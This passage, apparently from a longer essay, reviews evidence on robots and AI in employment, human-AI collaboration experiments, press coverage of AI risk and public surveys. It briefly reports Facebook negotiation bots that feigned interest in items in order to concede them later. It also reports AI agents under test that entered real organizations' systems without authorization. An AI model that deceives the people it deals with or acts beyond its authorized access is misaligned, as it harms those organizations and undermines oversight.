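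Better AI could also improve simulators, design stronger hands and find ways to learn from less data. Speeding up manufacturing would be harder. Agility's factory can make at most 10,000 robots a year, and actuators, the parts that turn energy into motion, can account for half the cost of a humanoid. China makes about 70% of actuators. A better actuator design doesn't help until someone has built the machines to produce it.

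Safety testing takes hours of robot operation as well as intelligence. If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*<sup>−λT</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *λ*, a company needs about 3/*λ* hours without a failure. For a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, the test takes about 30,000 hours, which 100 robots could complete in under two weeks. For one in 10 million hours, it takes about 30 million hours, or more than three years with 1,000 robots running constantly. A large change to the robot or its software could mean restarting the test. Simulation can replace some of this testing, but only where the simulator models physical contact accurately.

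These limits all apply to the physical world. The software feedback loop in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* runs on a constant number of chips, so it needs no robots or new factories. Slow robots therefore do not refute an intelligence explosion confined to software, though they count against any forecast that machines will take over physical work as soon as they can do research.

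## Studies of jobs and of people working with machines

Machines can replace workers without having human dexterity. Robot arms have welded and painted in car factories since the 1960s, and software now writes text and code. Goldberg argued that such machines don't cause mass unemployment, and that people working with machines are a realistic alternative to the singularity. Researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on both points.

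### The lump-of-labour fallacy

The assumption that there is a fixed amount of work, which Goldberg called the Luddite fallacy, is better known as the lump-of-labour fallacy. Suppose a machine doubles the output of each worker in an industry, and the price of the product halves. If *ε* is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price, the number of workers the industry needs changes by a factor of

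$$2^{\varepsilon-1}$$

If customers buy no more than before (*ε* = 0), half the jobs disappear, as the fallacy assumes. At an elasticity of 0.5 the industry keeps 71% of its workers, at 1 it keeps all of them, and at 2 it needs twice as many. Even when the industry shrinks, the compensation effects that Goldberg described can create work elsewhere.

This argument concerns the total number of jobs, not who gets them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online labour platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. The new work does little to help a translator who can't program. A critic can therefore be right that automation won't cause mass unemployment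 but wrong to tell a particular group of workers not to worry.

### Industrial robots before 2007

The best-known study of robots and jobs is *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They counted an area as more exposed to robots if many of its people had worked in industries that later adopted them. They measured adoption in the same industries in Europe, to avoid confusing the effects of robots with those of an American industry's other troubles.

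One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's population in work by about 0.39 percentage points, and wages by about 0.77%, relative to less exposed areas. Because robots also made goods cheaper for people elsewhere, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated smaller national losses of 0.2 points in employment and 0.42% in wages. The country added roughly one robot per thousand workers in this period, so the national loss was around 400,000 jobs in a working-age population of about 200 million. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on a model of trade between areas.

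Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. They found no significant fall in total hours worked, but the share worked by low-skilled people fell. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, since a loss of 400,000 jobs can devastate a few manufacturing towns and barely affect national statistics.

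Both results support Goldberg's case against predictions of mass unemployment, but they concern machines that repeat a few movements in a factory. People who lost that work could look for jobs that no robot could do. The results are much weaker evidence about the effects of machines that could also do the new jobs.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most discussed evidence on present-day AI comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same firms until June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

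They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

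The 19% is a gap between employment in more and less exposed jobs, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If two occupations employ 100 people each, and ten people who would have joined the first join the second instead, employment becomes 90 and 110. The first then employs 18% fewer people than the second, though just as many people are in work. In the ADP data, growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. The decline came from firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them.

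The pattern fits the idea that AI replaces book knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used records of what people ask Claude, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with one. Young people's employment fell in jobs where requests to do a task were common, but not in jobs where requests for help were common.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole gap. When the three economists compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the paper, they say they can't yet answer definitively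 whether AI is responsible.

### The remote-work explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose a different cause in *The Broken Ladder*. Inexperienced workers need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder when colleagues work from home. Firms that went remote in the pandemic may therefore have come to prefer experienced staff. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, so researchers who look only at AI could mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

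Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four English-speaking countries. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared. They also found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors, which is better evidence than a list of jobs that people could in theory do from home.

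The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring. David Deming, a Harvard economist, told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that jobs exposed to AI had boomed in the pandemic, and by November 2022 had only fallen back to their earlier position relative to other jobs. Their relative position then fell 17 points below that level.

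They add that the gap has kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. This is weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it seems, because a worker hired at 22 stays in the 22-to-25 age group for four years. A single lasting drop in hiring in 2022 could therefore keep reducing the group's employment until 2026, even if nothing else changed. A stronger reply is that young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as receptionist and bank teller. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring.

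Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, is unconvinced by either explanation. He told Fortune that the remote-work paper measures both remote work and AI use only indirectly, and that employers tell him AI is "mainly an excuse for layoffs and not hiring". Deming thinks the two causes may be connected. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from his newsletter Forked Lightning, he argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could then take over. If so, there may be no clear way to divide the decline between the two causes.

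In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a sudden rise in unemployment among new graduates. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because graduates' unemployment always jumps in June. The 2026 rate was 7.3%, which Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, describes as higher than the year before but within the normal range. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available.

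This is good evidence against warnings of a graduate jobs crisis in 2026, but it doesn't contradict the ADP data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop still counts as employed. Graduates may also be the wrong group to watch. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that the decline in exposed occupations was among young workers without a degree, while the number of graduates in those occupations rose.

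Goldberg was therefore right in 2015 to distrust the claim that software would soon put masses of lawyers, journalists and programmers out of work. More than a decade later, there is no mass unemployment. But young people are getting fewer of the jobs that AI can help with, and AI is a plausible cause of part of the decline.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Goldberg's idea of multiplicity is harder to test with employment figures, since a firm may keep people on for many reasons besides their usefulness. Experiments can compare a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023.

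The experiments measured different things, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common scale:

$$g=\frac{\text{average score together}-\text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{typical spread of scores}}$$

On average, people working with AI did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

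The averages hide large differences:

| Experiments | *g* relative to the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Person better than AI when each works alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when each works alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one study illustrate the last two rows. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI also 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

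In nearly all the experiments, the person saw the AI's answer and made the final choice. When there are two possible answers, the person's judgement matters only when the two disagree. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone, *a* the AI's, and *q* the share of disagreements in which the person picks the right answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, their accuracy together is

$$ha+q\,[h(1-a)+a(1-h)]$$

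For the hotel reviews, a person who always deferred to the AI would have been right in 69% of disagreements. People using the AI were 69% accurate overall, which implies that they were right in only about 60% of disagreements. They overruled the AI too often, or at the wrong times. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

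Newer AI hasn't changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same team, found an average *g* of 0.53 relative to people alone and −0.35 relative to the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update included a test of the AI alone. The other 91% can be used to test whether AI helps people, but not whether people help AI, which multiplicity requires.

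This is the most serious evidence against Goldberg's alternative, and it may become stronger as AI improves. AI will outperform people alone at more tasks, and adding a person has tended to lower the score on such tasks. However, the experiments cover only tasks that a person and a machine can each do alone, and almost none gave each of them a separate part of the work. The three that did had an average gain of 0.22, but three experiments are too few to show a reliable effect. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering in their projects but gave up on good ideas too early, so a researcher who chose the ideas and left the engineering to the agents might well do better than either would alone.

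### The staff behind driverless taxis

Driverless taxi companies divide the work in this way on a large scale. When a Waymo car's software can't determine whether a lane is closed, for example, it can send a query to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a path. The software still steers and brakes. Other workers charge, clean and retrieve the cars, and in Atlanta the company has paid DoorDash couriers to shut doors that passengers left open.

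Mindell argued that no machine really works without people, and these workers are good evidence for him. But his claim doesn't say how many people a machine needs, and companies differ widely:

- Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car.
- Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed its taxi service, told CNBC in 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that a car was receiving help 2–4% of the time. The New York Times reported that it had about 1.5 operations workers per car in total.
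- Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

Remote help appears to be shrinking, though these figures come from different companies that use different definitions. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week at the time. With seventy people on duty at all times, remote staff work 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. A taxi driver must be present for the whole ride and the wait between passengers. Mindell can therefore be right that people remain part of the system even if most driving jobs disappear. The total effect on employment is less clear, because Waymo's figure excludes the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

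The average demand for help is also a poor guide to how many assistants are needed on the worst day. If each car needs help 2% of the time, 3,000 cars keep 60 assistants busy, and 70 are enough as long as the requests are spread out. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm, and that a surge in these requests caused delays. If a tenth of a 3,000-car fleet asked for help at once, 70 assistants would have 300 requests to handle.

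The cars' routine questions to remote staff are probably temporary, since each one shows engineers a situation that the software should learn to handle. Help in emergencies will be harder to eliminate, because emergencies are rare, differ from one another and often affect many cars at once. A company that cut its remote staff as the average number of requests fell would have fewer people available in emergencies.

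## What news, film and companies tell the public

Most people have never supervised an AI agent or encountered a humanoid robot, so they learn about both from news, films and the companies that make the technology. Goldberg and Winfield argued that the press exaggerates, but each relied on a few examples, which are easy to find. Researchers have to count headlines to learn whether absurd ones are typical.

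### How researchers count

The usual method is content analysis. Researchers choose some outlets and dates, search for articles with certain keywords, and discard those that mention AI only in passing. They then write questions with fixed answer choices, such as whether an article gives more weight to benefits or to harms. Several people, called coders, answer the questions separately for the same articles, and the researchers check how well the coders agree.

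Simple percentages of agreement are misleading when the subject is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 7% of articles as mentioning human extinction, but choose them at random without reading anything. They will still agree about 87% of the time, because both will usually answer "no". Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*<sub>o</sub> is how often the coders disagree, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would disagree by chance (13% in this example). The careless coders score about 0. To reach 0.8, a common standard for reliable coding, they could disagree on at most 2.6% of the articles.

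Coders can agree on how to classify articles even when the sample is biased. A search for "superintelligence" will turn up more frightening articles than a search for "AI", and a simple count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on page 20. Content analysis also measures only what outlets publish, and readers may not believe a claim that robots will take over.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

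The longest series comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Fast and Horvitz searched The New York Times from 1986 to 2016 and found more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked any hopes or fears it expressed, choosing from a list.

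Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period. The researchers found only 231 mentions of people losing control of AI, in fewer than 3% of the paragraphs. But the share of AI articles raising this fear had more than tripled since the 1980s.

Even a count of 231 may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if one worker out of three marked it. They checked this rule by hand for another fear, military uses of AI, and found that about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but missed 41% of the real mentions.

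The paper's title also overstates what newspaper coverage can show. Fast and Horvitz used the Times as a stand-in for public opinion, and supported this by pointing to a similar rise in talk of losing control of AI on Reddit between 2010 and 2015. Reddit's users aren't typical of the public, and many of them read the same news, so the match is weak evidence of what the public thought.

Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. Industry was also the largest group of sources, and reporters often repeated companies' claims about what AI could do. The exaggeration was therefore usually about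 products solving public problems rather than machines ending the human race.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analyzed 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Agreement between coders, measured by alpha, was generally above 0.8. Benefits were more prominent than drawbacks in 46% of the articles, and drawbacks were more prominent in 37%. Most articles contained no grand promises, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than grand promises. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it were mostly criticizing it.

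The choice of sources made a large difference. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product described, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Part of this gap probably comes from the subject, since reporters will call the company about a product launch and its critics about a scandal. Costs still dominated in 21% of the articles that quoted only interested parties, because the journalists had added their own criticism.

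### Extinction and loss of control since 2022

The largest recent count is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that reported some harm or risk. An article could fall into several of these categories:

| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting harm |
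|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs or election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy or bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, or 7.2% of those that reported harm but only 2.8% of all the articles on AI. Economic risks alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles reporting harm.

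An AI model, GPT-4o, did most of the coding, and it made many mistakes. Allaham and colleagues kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had found, and some of these contained many false positives. The two kinds of error partly cancel out:

$$\text{true share}\approx\text{measured share}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the fraction of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the fraction of real cases it finds. If precision were 65% and recall 70%, a measured share of 7.2% would mean a true share of about 6.7%. Errors of this size wouldn't change the conclusion that existential risk is a minor theme.

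*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study, covering six countries, placed 20% of the American articles reporting harm under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break as well as runaway machines, so the figure doesn't show that a fifth of the coverage is about runaway machines. Left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about failures of the chatbot kind, while right-leaning outlets paid more attention to extinction and loss of control. The 27-country study found a similar but small difference, with existential risk in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones.

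Other recent studies also suggest that apocalyptic coverage is uncommon. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023, which found less hype than the researchers had expected but a recurring assumption of "open-ended technological inevitability". That assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the apocalyptic stories, because a reporter can treat AI's advance as unstoppable without making wild predictions. In the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), coders rated 47% of 498 Danish articles positive and 32% neutral, which leaves at most 21% negative. However, these articles were about AI in companies, where apocalyptic claims are less likely to appear.

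*Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an opinion piece in Freethink, takes the opposite view. Its author, who previously wrote a book about the backlash against social media companies, considers the panic over AI "so much more extreme". She asked prominent technology journalists to explain it, and one answered that few other technologies seem to threaten humanity's existence. This is a reasonable explanation of why journalists write such stories, but interviews about extreme coverage can't show how common it is.

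She could still be right that readers see more of it than they used to. The number of articles about AI in the three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied rose sharply in 2023. If a newspaper increases its AI coverage from 100 articles a year to 500, and 3% mention extinction in both years, its readers see 15 such articles instead of three. Articles that mention extinction may also attract far more attention than reports on ordinary business software.

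The people reporters quote also make the singularity more visible. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* describes a report by the media-monitoring company Carma, which examined 12,000 articles from 2025. Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Elon Musk 27%, compared with 4% for Dario Amodei. Altman and Musk have since said that the singularity has begun. Carma sells media analysis, and its definitions may not match those of academic researchers, but its method alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

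Singularity stories were a small but visible share of AI news, at least until late 2024. Their share may well be higher now. The large international counts end before company heads began saying that the singularity was already here, and before the incidents of 2026.

### What films leave out

In a 2019 paper, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal grouped the themes of about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will let them live longer, but fear losing their humanity. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear losing interest in one another. They hope for power over their enemies, but fear that the machines will rise up.

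A film can explore serious subjects without forecasting anything. But it needs characters, so its AI usually has a face or a voice, wants something, and acts on its own. Real AI systems often fail in more ordinary ways, such as wrongly rejecting a loan application. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that fiction affects the researchers who build AI as well as the reporters who write about it.

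Film also affects the people who measure news coverage. Fast and Horvitz illustrated loss of control with Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, and with *Ex Machina*, in which a robot tricks its way out of captivity. A worker rating articles with those films in mind could easily overlook one about a trading program that its owners couldn't stop.

### Four stories and their corrections

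In June 2017, researchers at Facebook published a paper about chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. Each bot valued the items differently and tried to get the best deal. When two bots practised against each other, they began producing strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", because the researchers had rewarded them for good deals but not for good English. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the language readable.

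By the end of July, headlines claimed that Facebook's engineers had panicked and shut down an AI that had invented its own language. The stories left out the ordinary reason for changing the experiment. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. Gizmodo and the fact-checking site Snopes published corrections. One result in the paper might reasonably worry people. Without being programmed to, the bots sometimes pretended to want an item they didn't value so that they could concede it later.

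Sophia is a robot with a lifelike face, made by Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong. At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2017, a journalist interviewed it on stage and announced that Saudi Arabia had made it a citizen. News outlets around the world repeated the announcement. Few explained how much of Sophia's conversation was scripted or what rights the robot had gained, and the Saudi authorities hadn't explained those rights either. Critics soon pointed out that Saudi women still needed a male guardian's permission for many things, while Sophia had appeared alone and without a headscarf.

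A few weeks after Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to the robot Sophia, Ben Goertzel, then chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, told The Verge that Sophia did not have human-like general intelligence. He also defended the way the robot was presented, saying that a smiling robot makes people feel such intelligence may be near. Because the announcement was real, a reporter could quote it accurately and still give readers a false idea of the robot.

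**Tesla's Optimus, 2024.** At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, humanoid robots danced, poured drinks and chatted with guests. Musk predicted that Optimus would be the biggest product ever. He did not tell the audience how much the robots depended on teleoperation. Guests' videos spread within hours, and in one of them the voice of a robot serving drinks admitted that a person was assisting it. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Tesla's staff had controlled many of the interactions remotely, although the robots walked on their own.

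This correction was unusually fast, partly because reporters at the event were already suspicious. The robots had different voices and answered immediately, with matching gestures, as a person would. The omission still mattered because balancing on two legs and holding a conversation at a noisy party are quite different achievements, and the audience couldn't tell which of them the robots could do on their own.

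Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a social network where AI agents could post while people watched. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion and discussed a private language that people couldn't read. Andrej Karpathy called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently, and Musk described it as "just the very early stages of the singularity".

Wiz, a security company, then found that the site's database was open to strangers. About 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent. Even a genuine agent had an owner who could tell it what to write about. Language models have also learned from a lot of science fiction and internet forums, so it isn't surprising that they write about machine religions on a forum for machines. The open database was a less exciting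 but real danger, because a stranger could have used the exposed keys to take over other people's agents.

In all four cases, the missing facts made the machine seem more independent than it was, which supports Mindell's advice to look for the people behind an autonomous system. But the errors began in different places. Reporters invented the panic at Facebook, Hanson Robotics and Tesla staged their own demonstrations, and well-known technologists promoted Moltbook before anyone had checked it. Blaming the press for all of this would be unfair, especially since journalists also made several of the corrections. These four cases also can't show how often such mistakes happen, because they are all famous ones.

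### Religion, expectations and money

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci offered one explanation for the appeal of these stories. He compared the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and hope to live there in better bodies. In the modern version, that body is a machine that runs a copy of the person's mind.

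The resemblance to religion is real and may explain why readers find the singularity familiar, but it is much stronger in some authors than in others. Neither Good's argument about machines that design machines nor Russell's warning about badly chosen objectives includes a promise of eternal life. Armstrong and Sotala also found little sign that forecasters choose dates that would let them escape death. A warning can also resemble a religious one and still be true. People who feared nuclear war in 1962 had good reason to expect the world to end soon.

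Sociologists of expectations study how predictions affect the present. Vicsek and colleagues explain that promises about a technology attract investors, guide researchers and persuade governments, whether or not they come true. This theory fits the newspaper evidence well, since the few grand promises in their sample usually took up a sentence or two and were connected to people developing the product. Thais describes a "novelty trap" that resembles Winfield's account of researchers overpromising to funders.

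But a company that raises billions by predicting better AI can spend the money on chips and researchers, which can help make the prediction come true. The theory therefore explains why people make bold predictions better than it explains which predictions will fail. For example, Thais called driverless cars perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology and wrote that only a handful of prototypes had been tested on public roads. Musk had been wrong to call self-driving "almost" a solved problem in 2015, but two years after Thais's paper, Waymo was running a large driverless taxi service.

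Critics can exaggerate too. In a 2021 essay, the historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its own power but calls the result bad instead of good. If an advertising company boasts that it can control what people buy, a critic who warns that it controls people's minds helps the company sell advertising. Thais cites Vinsel in observing that critics as well as developers describe AI in magical or superhuman language.

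Vinsel's point is a useful check on untested claims, but it doesn't apply when the critic has independent evidence. A doctor who warns that a drug is strong enough to kill is not advertising it. Critics of the singularity can also engage in criti-hype. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) bases its description of the real danger on Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, and Zuboff's book was one of Vinsel's examples of criti-hype.

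El Louadi makes the strongest version of the commercial argument. He claims that an investment bubble inflates talk of existential risk, and that this talk is an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of money and computing power in a few companies. He thinks it also lets those companies present themselves as the only ones able to keep AI safe, which could protect them from regulation.

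The concentration of power is a serious problem, but the evidence that talk of speculative risks is a distraction is weak. El Louadi writes that these risks "dominate discourse", but Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in only 7% of articles about AI's harms, and societal risk in half of them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) concluded that existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms.

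Two of his charts also can't support his case against an intelligence explosion. The first shows AI improving smoothly, with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated that line by applying a known formula to the growth in computing power rather than plotting measured results. It would have been just as smooth if AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second shows yearly gains on a test called MMLU falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose, but gains on any test shrink as scores approach the maximum. His claim that nobody has observed sustained recursive self-improvement is better supported. It was true in November 2025 and still fits the public measurements.

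If warnings about AI were only advertising, it would also be hard to explain why many employees of AI laboratories, and some chief executives, asked for slower progress in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and Altman said he agreed. They were in effect asking to sell their next products later.

Companies and their employees may have selfish reasons to ask for a slowdown. A slowdown that binds everyone protects whoever is ahead, large companies can more easily afford strict rules, and a reputation for caution may win customers. Employees may also own shares in the company they want to slow down. These motives can't be ruled out, but a company gives better evidence of sincerity by stopping its own training or delaying its own product than by only calling on others to wait. OpenAI did both in 2026.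 Other executives disagreed, including Mark Zuckerberg, who suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He also had a commercial interest in being believed.

People on each side have something to gain, so their motives can't settle the question. A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Tobacco companies had a motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, and cancer charities had a motive to say that it does, but evidence about smokers settled the matter.

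### Alarming reports that were accurate

Some of the most alarming AI news of 2026 proved accurate when checked in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that AI agents under test had entered real organizations' systems without authorization. Outside investigators, including METR, examined OpenAI's case and confirmed the main facts. Both companies had reason to downplay the incidents, which raised doubts about their safety measures.

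Unlike the Moltbook episode, these break-ins had no hidden operator directing them, and they affected real organizations. People had still built the agents, set up the tests and in some cases configured them badly, so a headline about machines escaping on their own would leave out part of the cause. El Louadi had listed "strategic misalignment" among the things that nobody had observed. Whether these incidents qualify depends on the definition, but they make it much harder to dismiss agents that pursue a goal in harmful ways as science fiction.

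An AI agent needs hacking skill, network access and weak containment to break into a computer system. It doesn't need to design a better version of itself or be more intelligent than people in general, so such break-ins are not evidence of an intelligence explosion. A reporter could describe them as serious and frightening without mentioning the singularity.

A reader who had concluded from Facebook's chatbots and Moltbook that every AI scare is theatre would have been wrong about these incidents. The headlines would have helped little, because "AI agents organize without permission" could describe either Moltbook or a real attack. To tell the two apart, a reader would have to look in the article itself for records of what the agents did, an organization that had suffered a break-in, and an investigator from outside the company.

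## Surveys and experiments on what the public believes

Counting articles can't show what readers take from them. The charge that singularity stories distort public understanding is about readers' beliefs, and it holds only if three things are true:

1. Many people have false beliefs about what AI or robots can do.
2. Stories about a singularity or a machine takeover caused those beliefs.
3. The beliefs change what people choose or what governments do.

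Critics often add that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. But evidence on whether a story distracts people doesn't settle whether it misinforms them. An accurate report about a distant asteroid could distract readers from a flood, and a false report about robots could mislead readers without changing how much they worry about other problems.

False beliefs are hard to find in opinion polls because pollsters mostly ask what people expect or how they feel. An expectation that AI will do great harm by 2046, for example, can't be checked yet. Beliefs about what today's robots can do are much easier to check, but pollsters rarely ask about them.

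### Surveys from before ChatGPT

Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol who hopes to treat cancer with tiny particles, once read in the media that she wanted to inject patients with "a trillion killer nanobots". In *Dehyping robotics*, Hauert (2017) argued that headlines and popular science fiction largely drive the public's understanding of robotics. She thought this could affect government policy, the range of students who choose science, and whether people use robots.

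Her evidence came from a survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) describes face-to-face interviews with 978 people aged 15 and over in January and February 2016. Only 9% knew the term "machine learning", but 89% had heard of at least one of eight uses of it. The best known were computers that recognize speech (76%) and driverless vehicles (75%). Fewer had heard of military robots that make their own decisions (44%) or robots that help to care for older people at home (41%). Of those who had heard of at least one use, 75% had heard of them from mainstream media and 21% from entertainment.

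These figures show where people heard about machine learning, not what they believed about it. They also give little reason to blame science fiction, since far more people mentioned the news. When the interviewers asked about risks and benefits, they found little sign of panic: 29% thought the risks were greater, 29% thought the benefits were, and 36% thought they were equal. Some people in follow-up workshops may have made the opposite mistake to the one that worried Hauert. They doubted that the technology would work at all, because they thought humans were too unique for machines to understand.

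*Scary Robots*, a British survey published in 2019, provides better evidence of a false belief. When asked what AI was, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition, but 25% thought it meant robots. Films may well have given them that idea, though the survey can't show this.

In May 2015, the Chapman Survey of American Fears asked 1,541 adults how afraid they were of robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, AI itself, and people trusting AI to do work. On a scale from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid), the average answer was 1.93, just below "slightly afraid". The share of Americans who count as fearing robots depends on the cut-off score. A cut-off of 2.5 gives about 26%, but Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots* (2017) reports an analysis of the same survey that classed more than a third of participants as "technophobes". Neither figure measures how many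 people have unfounded fears, because a warehouse worker can have good reason to fear a robot that does warehouse work.

Gnambs and Appel's *Are robots becoming unpopular?* used surveys of 80,396 people in 27 European Union countries and found that attitudes to robots became more negative between 2012 and 2017. Few Europeans encountered a new kind of robot in those years, so news coverage is a plausible cause, but the surveys didn't record what people had read.

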